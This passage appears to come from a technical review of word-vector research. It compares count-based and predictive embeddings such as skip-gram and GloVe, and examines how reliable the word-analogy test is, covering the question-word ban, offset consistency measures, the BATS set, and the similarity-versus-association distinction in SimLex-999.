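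In the same experiment, vectors that met skip-gram's objective more closely were not always more useful. The shifted PPMI table almost exactly reached the optimum but did much worse than skip-gram on grammar questions. The compressed table with k = 5 missed the optimum by 95% but had the highest score on WordSim-353. Levy and Goldberg suspect that skip-gram does better on grammar because it gives extra weight to frequent pairs, and grammar questions depend on common words such as *the*, *many* and *had*.

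### A victory for prediction

Baroni and colleagues reached a very different verdict in the same year. They were experienced users of counting methods, annoyed by the triumphant tone of writing about predicting methods, and they admitted they had secretly hoped it was all hype. They built 36 counting models and 48 predicting models from the same 2.8 billion words of web pages, Wikipedia and the British National Corpus. The counting models differed in window, weighting (PMI or a related measure that favours frequent pairs) and method of compression, if any. The predicting models differed in window, vector length, training method and subsampling. All 48 were CBOW models, so the comparison did not include skip-gram.

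The table shows the best and worst scores for each approach on some of their tests. The best scores use the best settings for each test, and the worst scores come from the single model of each kind that did worst on average. Correlations are given for the similarity lists and the typicality test, and percentages for the rest:

| Test | Counting, best | Predicting, best | Counting, worst | Predicting, worst |
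|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| MEN (1,000 pairs) | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Choosing a synonym from four words | 76 | 91 | 49 | 71 |
| Sorting 402 nouns into 21 categories | 66 | 75 | 24 | 65 |
| Google analogies | 49 | 68 | 1 | 27 |
| How typical a noun is as a verb's subject or object | 0.41 | 0.41 | −0.06 | 0.33 |

Predictive models beat counting models on nearly every task. They were also much less sensitive to poor settings, which matters when there is no test to guide the choice of settings. Baroni and colleagues recommended switching to the predictive models and wrote that improving them would bring more gains than further work on counting.

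Baroni and colleagues did notice a sign that prediction alone was not the explanation. Collobert's earlier vectors, which also came from a network trained to judge words in context, did worse than the counting models on most of the tests. If Baroni and colleagues had chosen those vectors to represent prediction, they would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

### Settings that only one side had

Levy and colleagues suspected that word2vec was outperforming counting methods because of its settings. The software weights nearby context words more heavily, drops some occurrences of frequent words, subtracts ln k from the target and raises context frequencies to the power 3/4. None of these choices requires a neural network, so they applied them to tables of counts too. They then compared 672 sets of vectors trained on the same 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia: 72 PPMI tables, 432 compressed tables,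 144 skip-gram models and 24 GloVe models. Every compressed or trained vector had 500 numbers.

Levy and colleagues added two settings that apply after training. One concerns compression by singular value decomposition, which gives each word an entry for every pattern and each pattern a strength. The textbook method multiplies the entries by the strengths, but one can also multiply by the square roots of the strengths or leave the strengths out. The textbook method did much worse than the other two. With a window of five words, its average correlation on the similarity tests was 0.534, compared with 0.612 for square roots and 0.616 for no strengths. They had no theoretical explanation for the difference, but they advised against the textbook method.

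The other setting adds each word's output vector to its input vector instead of discarding it. The dot product of two such sums has four terms:

(v₁ + u₁) · (v₂ + u₂) = v₁ · v₂ + u₁ · u₂ + v₁ · u₂ + u₁ · v₂

where v₁ and v₂ are the input vectors of the two words and u₁ and u₂ are their output vectors. The terms v₁ · v₂ and u₁ · u₂ measure whether the words have similar contexts, and the other two measure whether the words occur together. The sum should therefore suit tests of relatedness and do harm where co-occurrence is beside the point. It did roughly that for skip-gram. The best score rose by 2.2 points on the pairs from WordSim-353 chosen for relatedness, and fell by 2.3 points on SimLex-999, which rates similarity alone, and by 7.5 points on the MSR analogies.

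To avoid choosing settings on the questions that they would later score, Levy and colleagues split each test in half, tuned on one half, tested on the other, and then swapped the halves. These are the results with a window of two words. The similarity column is the mean of their six similarity tests, and the other columns give percentages of correct answers:

| Method | Similarity | Google, 3CosAdd | Google, 3CosMul | MSR, 3CosAdd | MSR, 3CosMul |
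|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPMI rows | 0.611 | 55.2 | 67.7 | 30.6 | 53.5 |
| Compressed PPMI | 0.633 | 55.4 | 59.1 | 40.8 | 46.8 |
| Skip-gram | 0.630 | 67.6 | 68.9 | 61.7 | 64.4 |
| GloVe | 0.573 | 64.9 | 66.6 | 54.0 | 59.1 |

Skip-gram and compressed counts did about equally well on similarity. On the Google analogies, skip-gram was about one point ahead of PPMI with 3CosMul, or 3.7 points ahead when each method used its best window. Its only large lead was 11 points, on the MSR set. Levy and colleagues guess that skip-gram makes better use of articles and other function words, perhaps because it also learns which words occur together less often than chance, information that PPMI discards.

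Tuning often mattered more than the choice of method. Moving from plain settings to the best ones raised scores by more than six points on average, and by up to 15.7. The power of 3/4 alone raised PPMI's score on MSR from 44.3% to 53.5%. It was the only setting Levy and colleagues recommended using without testing, since it almost never lowered scores. The others helped one method and hurt another. Subtracting ln k with k above 1 raised skip-gram's analogy scores by two or three points but lowered compressed PPMI's by about 14. Subsampling, which Mikolov and colleagues had recommended, lowered skip-gram's best analogy scores by four or five points in these tests, while slightly raising most of its similarity scores.

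These results explain much of the advantage that Baroni and colleagues reported for word2vec. Their word2vec models used the power of 3/4 and the shift by ln k, but their counting models didn't. Their compressed tables also used the full strengths, though this can't fully explain the gap, because their best counting model was an uncompressed PPMI table. On the analogies, the scoring rule probably mattered as well. Baroni and colleagues used addition, and Levy and colleagues also found PPMI 12 points behind skip-gram on the Google set when they used addition.

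Levy and colleagues wrote that they had refuted the claim that prediction is superior to counting. That is fair for similarity and for facts such as capital cities, but their own MSR scores are an exception, and they caution that other data and settings might give other results. They still recommend skip-gram as a baseline because it never did badly on any test, trained fastest and used the least memory and disk space. When they moved to 10.5 billion words, the counting methods needed too much memory to run, while skip-gram's MSR score with a window of ten rose from 55.7% to 72.9%. More text helped less with similarity, where careful tuning on the small corpus beat using the large one on three of the six tests.

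So the counts contain most of what skip-gram learns, and skip-gram's contribution is to store it in a few hundred numbers per word. The direct factorisation by Karkada and colleagues also supports this, since it almost matched word2vec on the analogies.

### Text without the related pairs

A comparison on one corpus can show that the counts contain the relations, but not which counts matter. Obvious candidates are the counts from sentences that mention both words of a pair, such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain". In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) removed these sentences and retrained the vectors.

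They worked through one relation at a time. For capital cities, they deleted every sentence that contained both a capital and its country. Deleting text also makes the words rarer, so in another version they replaced each deleted sentence with two new ones, one containing the capital and the other the country. A stricter version of each procedure targeted every sentence with any two words from the relation's list, such as Madrid and France. They needed 156 versions of the text and about 83 days of computing on one 48-core machine.

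Most of their results are for CBOW, but they repeated the Google questions with skip-gram, using 300 numbers per vector and a window of ten words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under 3CosAdd. The web text is a corpus of 3 billion words, from which they used 80% of the sentences for training and kept the rest as replacements. They tested deletion without replacement on Wikipedia:

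| Relation | Web, full text | Web, pairs replaced | Web, strict version | Wikipedia, full text | Wikipedia, pairs deleted | Wikipedia, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of well-known countries | 61.7 | 51.0 | 48.2 | 68.0 | 52.0 | 45.9 |
| Capitals of the world | 49.8 | 34.0 | 33.5 | 70.0 | 44.6 | 42.2 |
| Currencies | 12.1 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 31.2 | 23.6 | 19.2 |
| Cities and states | 16.6 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 19.9 | 8.9 | 10.5 |
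| Male and female | 82.0 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 71.2 | 61.5 | 59.1 |
| Nationality adjectives | 92.4 | 89.2 | 87.9 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 96.7 |
| Mean | 52.4 | 43.5 | 41.5 | 60.0 | 48.2 | 45.6 |

The models kept most of their accuracy. Even after the strict deletion, skip-gram answered 42% of the questions about world capitals, where a random guess would almost never be right. Chiang and colleagues call the damage marginal, which is fair for the 20 relations they took from the BATS set, where CBOW's mean score on the web text fell from 18.3% to 16.4% with replacement. But it understates the damage for capitals, where about a third of the correct answers were lost in both corpora, and for cities and states on Wikipedia, where more than half were lost.

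Lower word frequency doesn't explain the loss. With CBOW on the web text, the mean on the Google relations was 43.7% after deletion alone and 43.9% after replacement. Chiang and colleagues also checked whether pairs lost more when their words had occurred together unusually often. The correlation was positive but weak, averaging 0.11 and reaching 0.32 only for the male and female pairs.

The wrong answers suggest another reason for the drop. When the CBOW model trained without the pairs had to find the word that goes with *Spain* as *Canberra* goes with *Australia*, it ranked *Barcelona* first, *Valencia* second and *Madrid* fifth. The deletion had removed the sentences that mention Madrid and Spain together, including the other words in them that served as context for both. It had kept the sentences about Barcelona and Spain, because Barcelona isn't a capital. This puts the right answer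 at a disadvantage to the most similar wrong ones, which probably explains part of the drop without any damage to the offset. The loss was also smaller under more lenient scoring, which fits this explanation. On Wikipedia, skip-gram had the right world capital among its ten nearest words for 93.7% of the questions with the full text and 78.6% without the pairs, a smaller loss than in exact answers.

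Korchinski and colleagues removed only the co-occurrences of related pairs, such as *king* with *queen*, rather than whole sentences. They set the entries for these pairs to zero in a table of co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia, then built vectors from the strongest patterns in the logarithmic table. Accuracy on the analogies fell only minimally, whether they removed the pairs for one relation or for all relations at once. These were not skip-gram vectors, and the vocabulary had only 10,000 words, but the contrast with Chiang and colleagues supports the idea that deleting whole sentences lowers accuracy mostly because it also removes the other words in them.

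They repeated the test in their attribute model with eight attributes, removing the pairs that differ only in the strongest attribute or only in the weakest. In both cases, accuracy was still perfect with eight dimensions, but it broke down as they added many more, because the missing entries in the table act as noise. The Wikipedia vectors showed the same effect.

Both experiments rule out the simplest explanation, that the vectors record pairs the text mentions together. Words such as *embassy* and *government* place *Madrid* near other capitals, and words such as *Spanish*, which even the strict deletion leaves in place, put it near other Spanish things. The experiments don't separate the effects of these indirect sources.

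### Offsets in other networks

Like skip-gram, the counting methods treat text as a bag of neighbouring words. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig had already found vector offsets that encode relations in a non-linear recurrent network in 2013. Current language models are transformers, which are deeper still and compute a new vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters. They gave the models examples of a relation in the prompt, such as Poland and Warsaw, and looked at how the models completed a new case, such as China. For capital cities, capital letters and past tenses, a key part of the mechanism was often that one of the model's feedforward layers added a vector that turned the first word into the second. With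 skip-gram vectors, researchers do the arithmetic themselves after training.

Testing for parallelograms is harder in a transformer, because a word has no single vector. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) compares Athens − Greece with Beijing − China by passing each word through the model and taking the vector of its last token at a chosen layer. All the words in a task get the same prefix, because a word on its own can be ambiguous.

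*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) extends the test from words to whole sequences. A typical question, on models trained on sequences of digits, is whether

⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ ≈ ⟨2 5 7⟩

The right sequence ranked first in 99.2% of cases. The only candidates were the sequences used in the test, which makes this easier than searching a whole vocabulary. The paper attributes the result to how the vectors are built. If a sequence's vector is the sum of one part for each digit in its position, the parts for 3 in first place, 1 in second and 0 in third cancel, and the parts for 2, 5 and 7 remain.

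## Checks on the analogy test itself

Word vectors can give the right answer to an analogy question even when the two offsets point in clearly different directions, as in the example with invented cosines for *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen*. From 2016 on, several researchers checked how much this inflates the scores of real vectors. They found that much of the problem comes from a rule that few people outside the field knew about: 3CosAdd excludes the question words as possible answers.

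### How a nearest neighbour passes for an analogy

Take the question "*banana* is to *bananas* as *dog* is to which word?" and some invented vectors of three numbers. The target is dog − banana + bananas, which comes to (10, 0, 1):

| Word | Vector | Cosine with the target |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (10, 0, 0) | 0.995 |
| dogs | (10, 0, −1) | 0.980 |
| cat | (9, 4, 0) | 0.909 |
| bananas | (0, 10, 1) | 0.010 |
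| banana | (0, 10, 0) | 0.000 |

The offset from *banana* to *bananas* is (0, 0, 1), and the offset from *dog* to *dogs* is (0, 0, −1). These offsets point in opposite directions, so the vectors have no common plural direction. But *banana* and *bananas* are so close together that adding their offset to *dog* hardly moves it, and the word nearest to the result is still *dog*. The rule excludes *dog*, so the answer is the next nearest word, *dogs*, which counts as correct.

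Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how much this matters with real vectors by running 3CosAdd on the Google set alongside three other rules. The first ignores the example pair and returns the word nearest to b. The second returns the word nearest to a* + b, without subtracting a. The third is deliberately wrong and subtracts the offset instead of adding it. All four methods exclude the three question words from the possible answers.

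Linzen used three sets of skip-gram vectors, trained with negative sampling on the same text but with different windows. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Window | 3CosAdd | Nearest to b | Nearest to a* + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 53 | 11 | 12 |
| 5 words | 60 | 24 | 31 |
| 10 words | 58 | 25 | 32 |

With the two wider windows, choosing the word nearest to a* + b, which doesn't require computing an offset, got more than half of 3CosAdd's score, and choosing the word nearest to b alone got at least 40% of it. The vectors with the narrowest window had the lowest total score but gained the most from the offset, so a researcher who compared only total scores would rank them last even though they give the strongest evidence for offsets.

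The average combines relations with very different results. With the five-word window, the nearest neighbour of a singular noun was its plural 70% of the time, and the perverse rule got 45% of the plurals right. The plural questions therefore mostly test whether a noun is close to its plural. For superlatives (*bad*, *worst*) the simple rules did poorly, so correct answers there must depend mostly on the offset.

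Linzen also reversed every question, so that "*debug* is to *debugging* as *scream* is to which word?" became "*debugging* is to *debug* as *screaming* is to which word?". The reversed question uses the same offset with the opposite sign, so the score should stay the same if it measures only the consistency of offsets. It fell by 11 points on average. The drop was steepest for American cities, from 69% to 17%, partly because a state has many cities and the test accepts only one. But the score for the capitals of well-known countries also fell, from 90% to 53%, and that explanation doesn't apply there because a country normally has one capital.

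### What happens without the ban

When Linzen allowed the question words as answers, the nearest word to the target was b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%. Linzen admits that a person solving the puzzle would also rule those words out, but a rule built into the solver is not evidence about the geometry of the vectors.

Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, got similar results with GloVe. These are the percentages of correct answers on the Google set:

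| Numbers per vector | Question words barred | Question words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.2 | 30.4 |
| 100 | 63.2 | 33.5 |
| 300 | 71.9 | 19.4 |

With the ban, longer vectors look better and better. Without it, the longest vectors do worst.

Schluter concluded that the two words of a pair are often so close that they cancel each other out, as in the banana example. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, reject this explanation. In the Google News skip-gram vectors, the offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves, so adding one moves the target a long way. They show that what matters is the direction. If all vectors have length 1, the lead of the right answer b* over b is

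(b + a* − a) · (b* − b) = (a* − a) · (b* − b) − [1 − cos(b, b*)]

The right answer, b*, beats b only if the dot product of the two offsets is larger than 1 − cos(b, b*). The squared length of the offset b* − b is twice that quantity. So if both pairs are equally close, the lengths cancel, and b* beats b only when the angle between the offsets is less than 60 degrees. In the invented example, the offsets from *man* to *woman* and from *king* to *queen* were exactly 60 degrees apart, so *king* would have tied with *queen* at 0.85 if the rule had allowed it as an answer.

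Real offsets are mostly further apart than that, so b usually wins.

### "Man is to computer programmer"

The ban distorts the results most when the sensible answer is one of the barred words. The best-known case comes from the title of *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, a 2016 paper about gender stereotypes in word vectors. Popular accounts repeated the example as proof that the vectors encoded a prejudice.

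Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, rewrote the standard software so that it could return any word, and reran such examples on the Google News vectors:

| Question | With the ban | Without the ban |
|---|---|---|
| man, computer programmer; woman, ? | homemaker | computer programmer |
| man, doctor; woman, ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he, doctor; she, ? | nurse | doctor |

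The usual rule excludes *doctor* as an answer, so even unbiased vectors could not have returned it. Nissim and colleagues argue that it is unfair to call vectors biased for this. They also ask what the unbiased answer would be if *doctor* is excluded, and find that people who pose such questions rarely say.

The answers in the right-hand column don't show that the vectors are unbiased either. Without the ban on returning a word from the question, "man is to king as woman is to which word?" gives *king*, and accuracy on the whole Google set falls from 74% to 21%. The arithmetic returns the word it started from for most questions, whether or not they are about jobs, so *computer programmer* is as uninformative an answer as *homemaker*. Nissim and colleagues have no doubt that word vectors encode human biases, but they think analogies are the wrong tool for finding them.

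The way researchers pick examples makes this worse. In a 2019 paper on racial and religious stereotypes, Thomas Manzini and colleagues reported that *christian* is to *familial* as *muslim* is to *warzone*. When Nissim and colleagues reran the query on the same vectors, *warzone* ranked 7,172nd on average.

For some questions, the only correct answer is one of the question's own words, which the test bars. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, give the example "*snow* is to *white* as *sugar* is to which word?", where the answer is again *white*. The same problem affects questions about countries that share a language, and about Singapore, whose capital has the same name.

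### A broader set of questions

The Google set has only 14 relations, and more than half of its semantic questions are about capital cities. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced the larger BATS set to test how widely the method works. BATS has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, or about 98,000 questions. Ten relations are inflections (*student*, *students*) and ten are derivations, which form new words with prefixes and suffixes (*create*, *recreate*). Another ten are dictionary relations such as synonyms, opposites and parts of a whole. The last ten are facts about the world, such as capitals and animal sounds.

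The grammar part leaves out words that belong to more than one part of speech, such as *walks* (noun or verb). BATS also accepts several answers when several are right, so *dog* may go with *canine* or *mammal*. Other test sets allow only one answer, but Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier (2017) point out in *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain* that a question doesn't always have a single right answer. Rogers and colleagues give the example "*trout* is to *river* as *lion* is to which word?", for which *den*, *savanna* and *zoo* are all defensible.

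Gladkova and colleagues trained GloVe on 5 billion words. It answered 80.4% of the Google questions and 28.5% of the BATS questions. Compressed co-occurrence counts scored 22.1% on BATS, and both methods found much the same relations easy or hard. These are some of the scores for the counts:

| Relation | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Athens, Greece | 77% |
| Regular plurals | student, students | 71% |
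| Comparatives | strong, stronger | 61% |
| Opposites, either-or | up, down | 33% |
| Male and female | actor, actress | 25% |
| Verbs with *re-* | create, recreate | 24% |
| Exact synonyms | sofa, couch | 16% |
| Animals and their young | cat, kitten | 2% |
| Members and groups | player, team | 0% |
| Animals and their homes | fox, den | 0% |

Relations from the Google set are near the top of this list. *Actor* and *actress* are an exception, although they are a male–female pair like *king* and *queen*, the pair that made the method famous.

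The mistakes fit the nearest-neighbour account. Given *cherry* and *red*, the counting vectors completed *potato* with *potatoes*. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka later found in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (2016) that, given *student* and *class*, the answer for *bird* was *birds* instead of *flock*. Given *lion* and *pride*, the answer for *bird* was *ambition*, because the vector for *pride* combines two meanings, a group of lions and a feeling.

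### Distance to the answer

Rogers and colleagues sorted the BATS questions by the cosine between b and its correct partner b*. For the Google News skip-gram vectors, with 3CosAdd and the usual ban, the results were:

| Cosine between b and b* | Share of questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | 36% | 2% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 17% | 6% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 18% | 27% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 18% | 58% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 10% | 78% |
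| above 0.8 | 1.5% | 84% |

More than half of the questions have a cosine below 0.5, and 3CosAdd almost never solves them. The method works when the answer is close by. Rogers and colleagues regard this as a basic limit, because a word takes part in hundreds of relations and can't be close to all its partners at once. On their reading, a model's analogy score depends mostly on whether its neighbourhoods favour the relations that the test makers happened to choose.

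The offset may still contribute to the results in the table. The offset theory itself predicts some link between closeness and success, because if *Paris* and *France* differed only by a capital-city direction, they would have to be similar in every other respect. Levy and Goldberg made this point in 2014.

A small test with the prefix *re-* is harder to answer in that way. Rogers and colleagues asked for the partner of *marry* ten times, with a different example pair each time. The distance from *marry* to *remarry* is the same in all ten questions, so only the example's offset can change the result:

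| Example pair | Answer for *marry* |
|---|---|
| apply, reapply | remarry |
| invest, reinvest | marries |
| discover, rediscover | marrying |
| tell, retell | betrothed |
| engage, reengage | eloped |
| acquire, reacquire | fiancée |

Only *apply* and *reapply* gave the right answer, *remarry*. The margins were small. With *invest* and *reinvest*, for example, *marries* scored 0.59 and *remarry* 0.57. Rogers and colleagues don't think a cleaner corpus would remove the variation, since there is no reason to expect *re-* to change every verb's contexts by the same amount. They add that people's judgements of word structure also vary by degree. For instance, people see *settlement* as more clearly built from parts than *government*.

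### Could the offsets be chance?

Schluter goes further and argues that the distributional hypothesis doesn't predict analogies. Training groups *Frenchman*, *Spaniard* and *Dane* together, and likewise *French*, *Spanish* and *Danish*, but Schluter sees no reason why the arrangement inside one group should match the arrangement inside the other. Swapping the vectors of *Frenchman* and *Dane* would leave the average similarity among the nationality words unchanged, but *Danish* would then pair with *Frenchman*. Schluter concludes that analogies in word vectors arise more or less by chance.

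The swap leaves similarities within the group unchanged, but it changes the similarity between *Frenchman* and *French*, so it is less harmless than the argument requires. It would also ruin skip-gram's predictions, because the model would predict the contexts of *Frenchman* for *Dane* and place *Copenhagen* near the wrong word. The argument still shows that a good score on a similarity test guarantees nothing about analogies.

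Schluter has a better case against the pictures that often accompany analogy results, in which parallel lines connect countries to their capitals. Researchers usually draw them with principal component analysis, which finds the two directions along which the points vary most. If the points are only countries and capitals, and each kind forms a cluster, the main direction of variation will run from one cluster to the other. The lines will then look roughly parallel however the countries and capitals are paired.

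### Measuring the offsets directly

The shuffling argument suggests a test, and Fournier and colleagues ran it. They first split 3CosAdd's score for the right answer into parts. Apart from a common factor, it is

b · b* + (a* − a) · (b* − b) + (a* − a) · b

The first part is the similarity of the pair in question, and the second is the similarity of the two offsets, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The third part doesn't involve the answer. Averaged over each BATS relation, the similarity of the pair was large and nearly always exceeded the similarity of the offsets. The offset similarity was still positive for every relation, so the offsets did have something in common.

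To find out how much, they defined two measures. The offset concentration score is the average cosine between the offsets of all pairs in a relation. It would be 1 if every country-capital offset pointed in the same direction. But the score can also be well above zero just because countries lie in one region and capitals in another. Every offset then leads from the first region to the second, even for a mismatched pair such as France and Ottawa.

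The pairing consistency score corrects for that. Fournier and colleagues shuffled the end words of a relation's pairs 50 times, so that France might be paired with Ottawa and China with Paris. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine between two true offsets is higher than one between two shuffled offsets. Chance level is 0.5, and a score of 1 means that every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one.

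For the Google News skip-gram vectors, the results were:

| Type of relation | Concentration, true pairs | Concentration, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivations | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Facts about the world | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Dictionary relations | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflections passed clearly, and derivations passed by a smaller margin. Facts and dictionary relations scored barely above chance. The offsets for facts are more parallel than those for derivations, but shuffling the pairs hardly changes this, so most of the parallelism comes from the regions of the vector space that the words occupy. When Fournier and colleagues paired starting words with end words from a different relation of the same type, the concentration for facts was 0.26, higher than for the true pairs.

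All four average cosines are also far below 0.5, the point at which the right answer would start to beat b if question words were allowed as answers. The ban on question words therefore affects more than a few cases. The method relies on the offset to carry b to the right answer, and offsets this far from parallel can't do that.

Pairing consistency, the direct measure, also ranks the relations and the models differently from 3CosAdd. The skip-gram vectors scored higher on facts (19.8%) than on derivations (15.8%) by 3CosAdd, but higher on derivations than on facts by pairing consistency. Numberbatch, a set of vectors that draws on a hand-built network of general knowledge, did worse than skip-gram on 3CosAdd but better on pairing consistency for all four types of relation. Fournier and colleagues concluded that the arithmetic test is unfit for use but that the regularities are real. They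 want researchers to measure pairing consistency instead.

Their scores are averages over ten relations of each type, so a particular relation, such as country to capital, may score higher or lower than the average for its type. A score above 0.5 shows only that the true offsets are more parallel than shuffled ones, not that they are parallel enough to be useful.

### Learning a relation from many pairs

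Drozd and colleagues think the fault lies in relying on a single example pair rather than in the vectors, because any one pair has quirks, such as the extra senses of *queen*. They tried two ways of learning a relation from about 50 pairs and tested each on pairs it had not seen. One adds the average offset of the example pairs to b. The other, LRCos, turns the question "what is to France as Tokyo is to Japan?" into "which word belongs with *Tokyo* and *Beijing*, and is closest to *France*?". It trains a classifier to recognise the class formed by the second words of the example pairs, here capital cities, then multiplies each candidate's probability of belonging to that class by its cosine with b, here *France*.

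On BATS, with skip-gram vectors trained on about 5 billion words, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Type of relation | 3CosAdd | Average offset | LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 61.0 | 69.8 | 87.2 |
| Derivations | 11.2 | 15.2 | 45.6 |
| Facts about the world | 26.5 | 34.6 | 43.6 |
| Dictionary relations | 9.1 | 9.6 | 15.4 |

The vectors contain more information than 3CosAdd can extract. LRCos scored four times as high as 3CosAdd on derivations. It also doesn't need the rule that bans the question words as answers. When Rogers and colleagues lifted that rule, using GloVe vectors, LRCos stayed at about 44%, while 3CosAdd fell from 26% to 6%. Neither method handles dictionary relations such as synonymy. Drozd and colleagues suggest that LRCos fails on them because the synonyms of assorted words don't form a class that a classifier could learn.

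This is a better defense of the vectors than of the offsets. The average offset from countries to capitals equals the average capital minus the average country, so shuffling the pairs doesn't change it. LRCos doesn't learn which capital belongs to which country either. Both methods combine general information about the kind of word to look for with closeness to b, which picks out the individual answer.

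### How many bits the analogy adds

Montalvão (2022), in *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests*, measured the two contributions in bits. The paper treats each question as a guessing game with two hints. One hint is that the answer lies near b, and the other is the offset from the example pair. A hint provides one bit if it halves the number of candidate words. Without hints, finding the answer among the 400,000 words of the GloVe vocabulary takes 18.6 bits.

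To estimate how many words remain after a hint, Montalvão looked at where the right answer came in the ranked list. An answer in third place, for instance, counts as one of five equally likely candidates, since it would be the middle one of five. The averages were:

| Questions | Bits from closeness to b | Bits from the offset |
|---|---|---|
| Google set | 15.3 | 1.8 |
| BATS, inflections | 14.9 | 1.9 |
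| BATS, derivations | 9.6 | 0.9 |
| BATS, facts | 10.6 | 2.4 |
| BATS, dictionary relations | 11.4 | −1.0 |

For dictionary relations, the offset hurt because it doubled the number of candidates. The offset looks more important when measured by accuracy than when measured in bits. For nationalities (*Albania*, *Albanian*), closeness alone cuts 400,000 words to three or four and gives 30% accuracy. The offset then removes about half of the remaining candidates, and accuracy rises to 69%.

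Measuring in bits has its own bias, though. Almost any word vectors can rule out the 399,990 words unrelated to Albania, and only the choice among the last few depends on the relation. For superlatives, the offset contributed 5.1 bits and raised accuracy from 1.3% to 46.6%. Linzen also found that the simple rules failed on superlatives, although Linzen used skip-gram vectors and Montalvão used GloVe.

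### What is left of the 2013 claim

The relations that hold up best are the ones people find easiest. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, point out that anyone who sees *try* and *trying* can turn the made-up verb *zoop* into *zooping* without knowing what it means. They conclude that such questions reveal little about analogical reasoning. Skip-gram has no access to spelling, however, so it has to learn the link between *try* and *trying* from the contexts of the two words. Finding a common direction for such pairs is therefore a real result.

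The 2013 claim holds in part. Without any labels, skip-gram learns vectors whose offsets share a direction for many grammatical relations, and true pairs follow that direction more closely than shuffled pairs do. But "roughly constant" is too strong a description of these offsets, because two offsets for the same inflection have an average cosine of about 0.3. That fits the account of Karkada and colleagues, in which each offset is a shared vector plus a lot of noise. For facts about the world, skip-gram mostly sorts words into classes and puts the two words of a pair near each other. *Queen* is the nearest word to king − man + woman only after the software removes *king* from the candidates.

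## Where the vectors and human judgements of meaning part

People judge meaning by more than the contexts in which words occur, so cosine similarities and human judgements disagree in several places. The cause can be the training text, the way training turns that text into word-context pairs and vectors, or the use of cosine to compare the vectors.

### Related words that are not alike

*Coffee* and *cup* often occur together, but one is a drink and the other a container. The pair's rating in the WordSim-353 list is 6.8 out of 10, higher than that of *car* and *train*. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014), in *SimLex-999*, object that a model loses marks on such lists for correctly treating coffee and cups as dissimilar. They built a new list to separate similarity from association, the link between things that go together.

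They started from an experiment in which people wrote down the first related word that came to mind for each of about 5,000 cue words. This gave about 72,000 associated pairs, including synonyms, opposites and pairs that share only a topic. Hill and colleagues chose 900 of these and added 99 pairs with no association. They recruited 500 Americans, about 50 for each pair, and explained similarity to them through near-synonyms such as *cup* and *mug*. The instructions warned that *car* and *tyre* are related but not similar. The table shows how far the two measures can differ, with both on a scale from 0 to 10:

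| Pair | Association | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| student, pupil | 6.80 | 9.40 |
| attention, awareness | 0.10 | 8.73 |
| leave, enter | 2.16 | 1.38 |
| smart, dumb | 2.10 | 0.60 |
| dirty, narrow | 0.00 | 0.30 |

Another 100 people rated the WordSim-353 pairs under the new instructions, and the mean rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. The new ratings correlated with the old ones at 0.73 among the pairs that other researchers had sorted as similar or unrelated, and at only 0.38 among the related but dissimilar pairs.

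The models that Hill and colleagues tested on SimLex-999 scored between 0.098 and 0.414. Skip-gram scored highest, but it usually gets about 0.7 on WordSim-353. The average correlation between two SimLex-999 raters was 0.67, but as with MEN, this is not an upper limit for a model. On WordSim-353, the average correlation was 0.61 between two raters, but 0.76 between a single rater and the average of the others.

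All the neural models did worse on the 333 most strongly associated pairs than on the full list. This supports the explanation that dissimilar words get similar vectors when they often occur together.

### Narrow and wide windows

The window size affects which words end up close together. In the sentence "she poured hot coffee into a cup at breakfast", a window of two words on either side gives *coffee* the contexts *poured*, *hot*, *into* and *a*, and *tea* could have the same ones. *Cup* shares only *into* and *a* with *coffee*. With a window of ten, *coffee* and *cup* share seven of their eight contexts. A narrow window therefore tends to bring together words of the same kind, which fit the same slots in a sentence, and a wide one tends to bring together words on the same topic.

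In a skip-gram example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, the nearest words to *Hogwarts*, the school in the Harry Potter books, are other fictional schools such as *Sunnydale* when the window is two. With a window of five, they are words from the same books, such as *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy*. This fits Linzen's finding that the nearest neighbour alone answers more analogy questions when the window is wide.

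Window size has a much smaller effect on how well the vectors agree with human judgements. When Hill and colleagues cut skip-gram's window from ten words to two, its SimLex-999 score barely improved. The narrower window helped with adjectives and verbs but not clearly with nouns, and latent semantic analysis did slightly better with the ten-word window.

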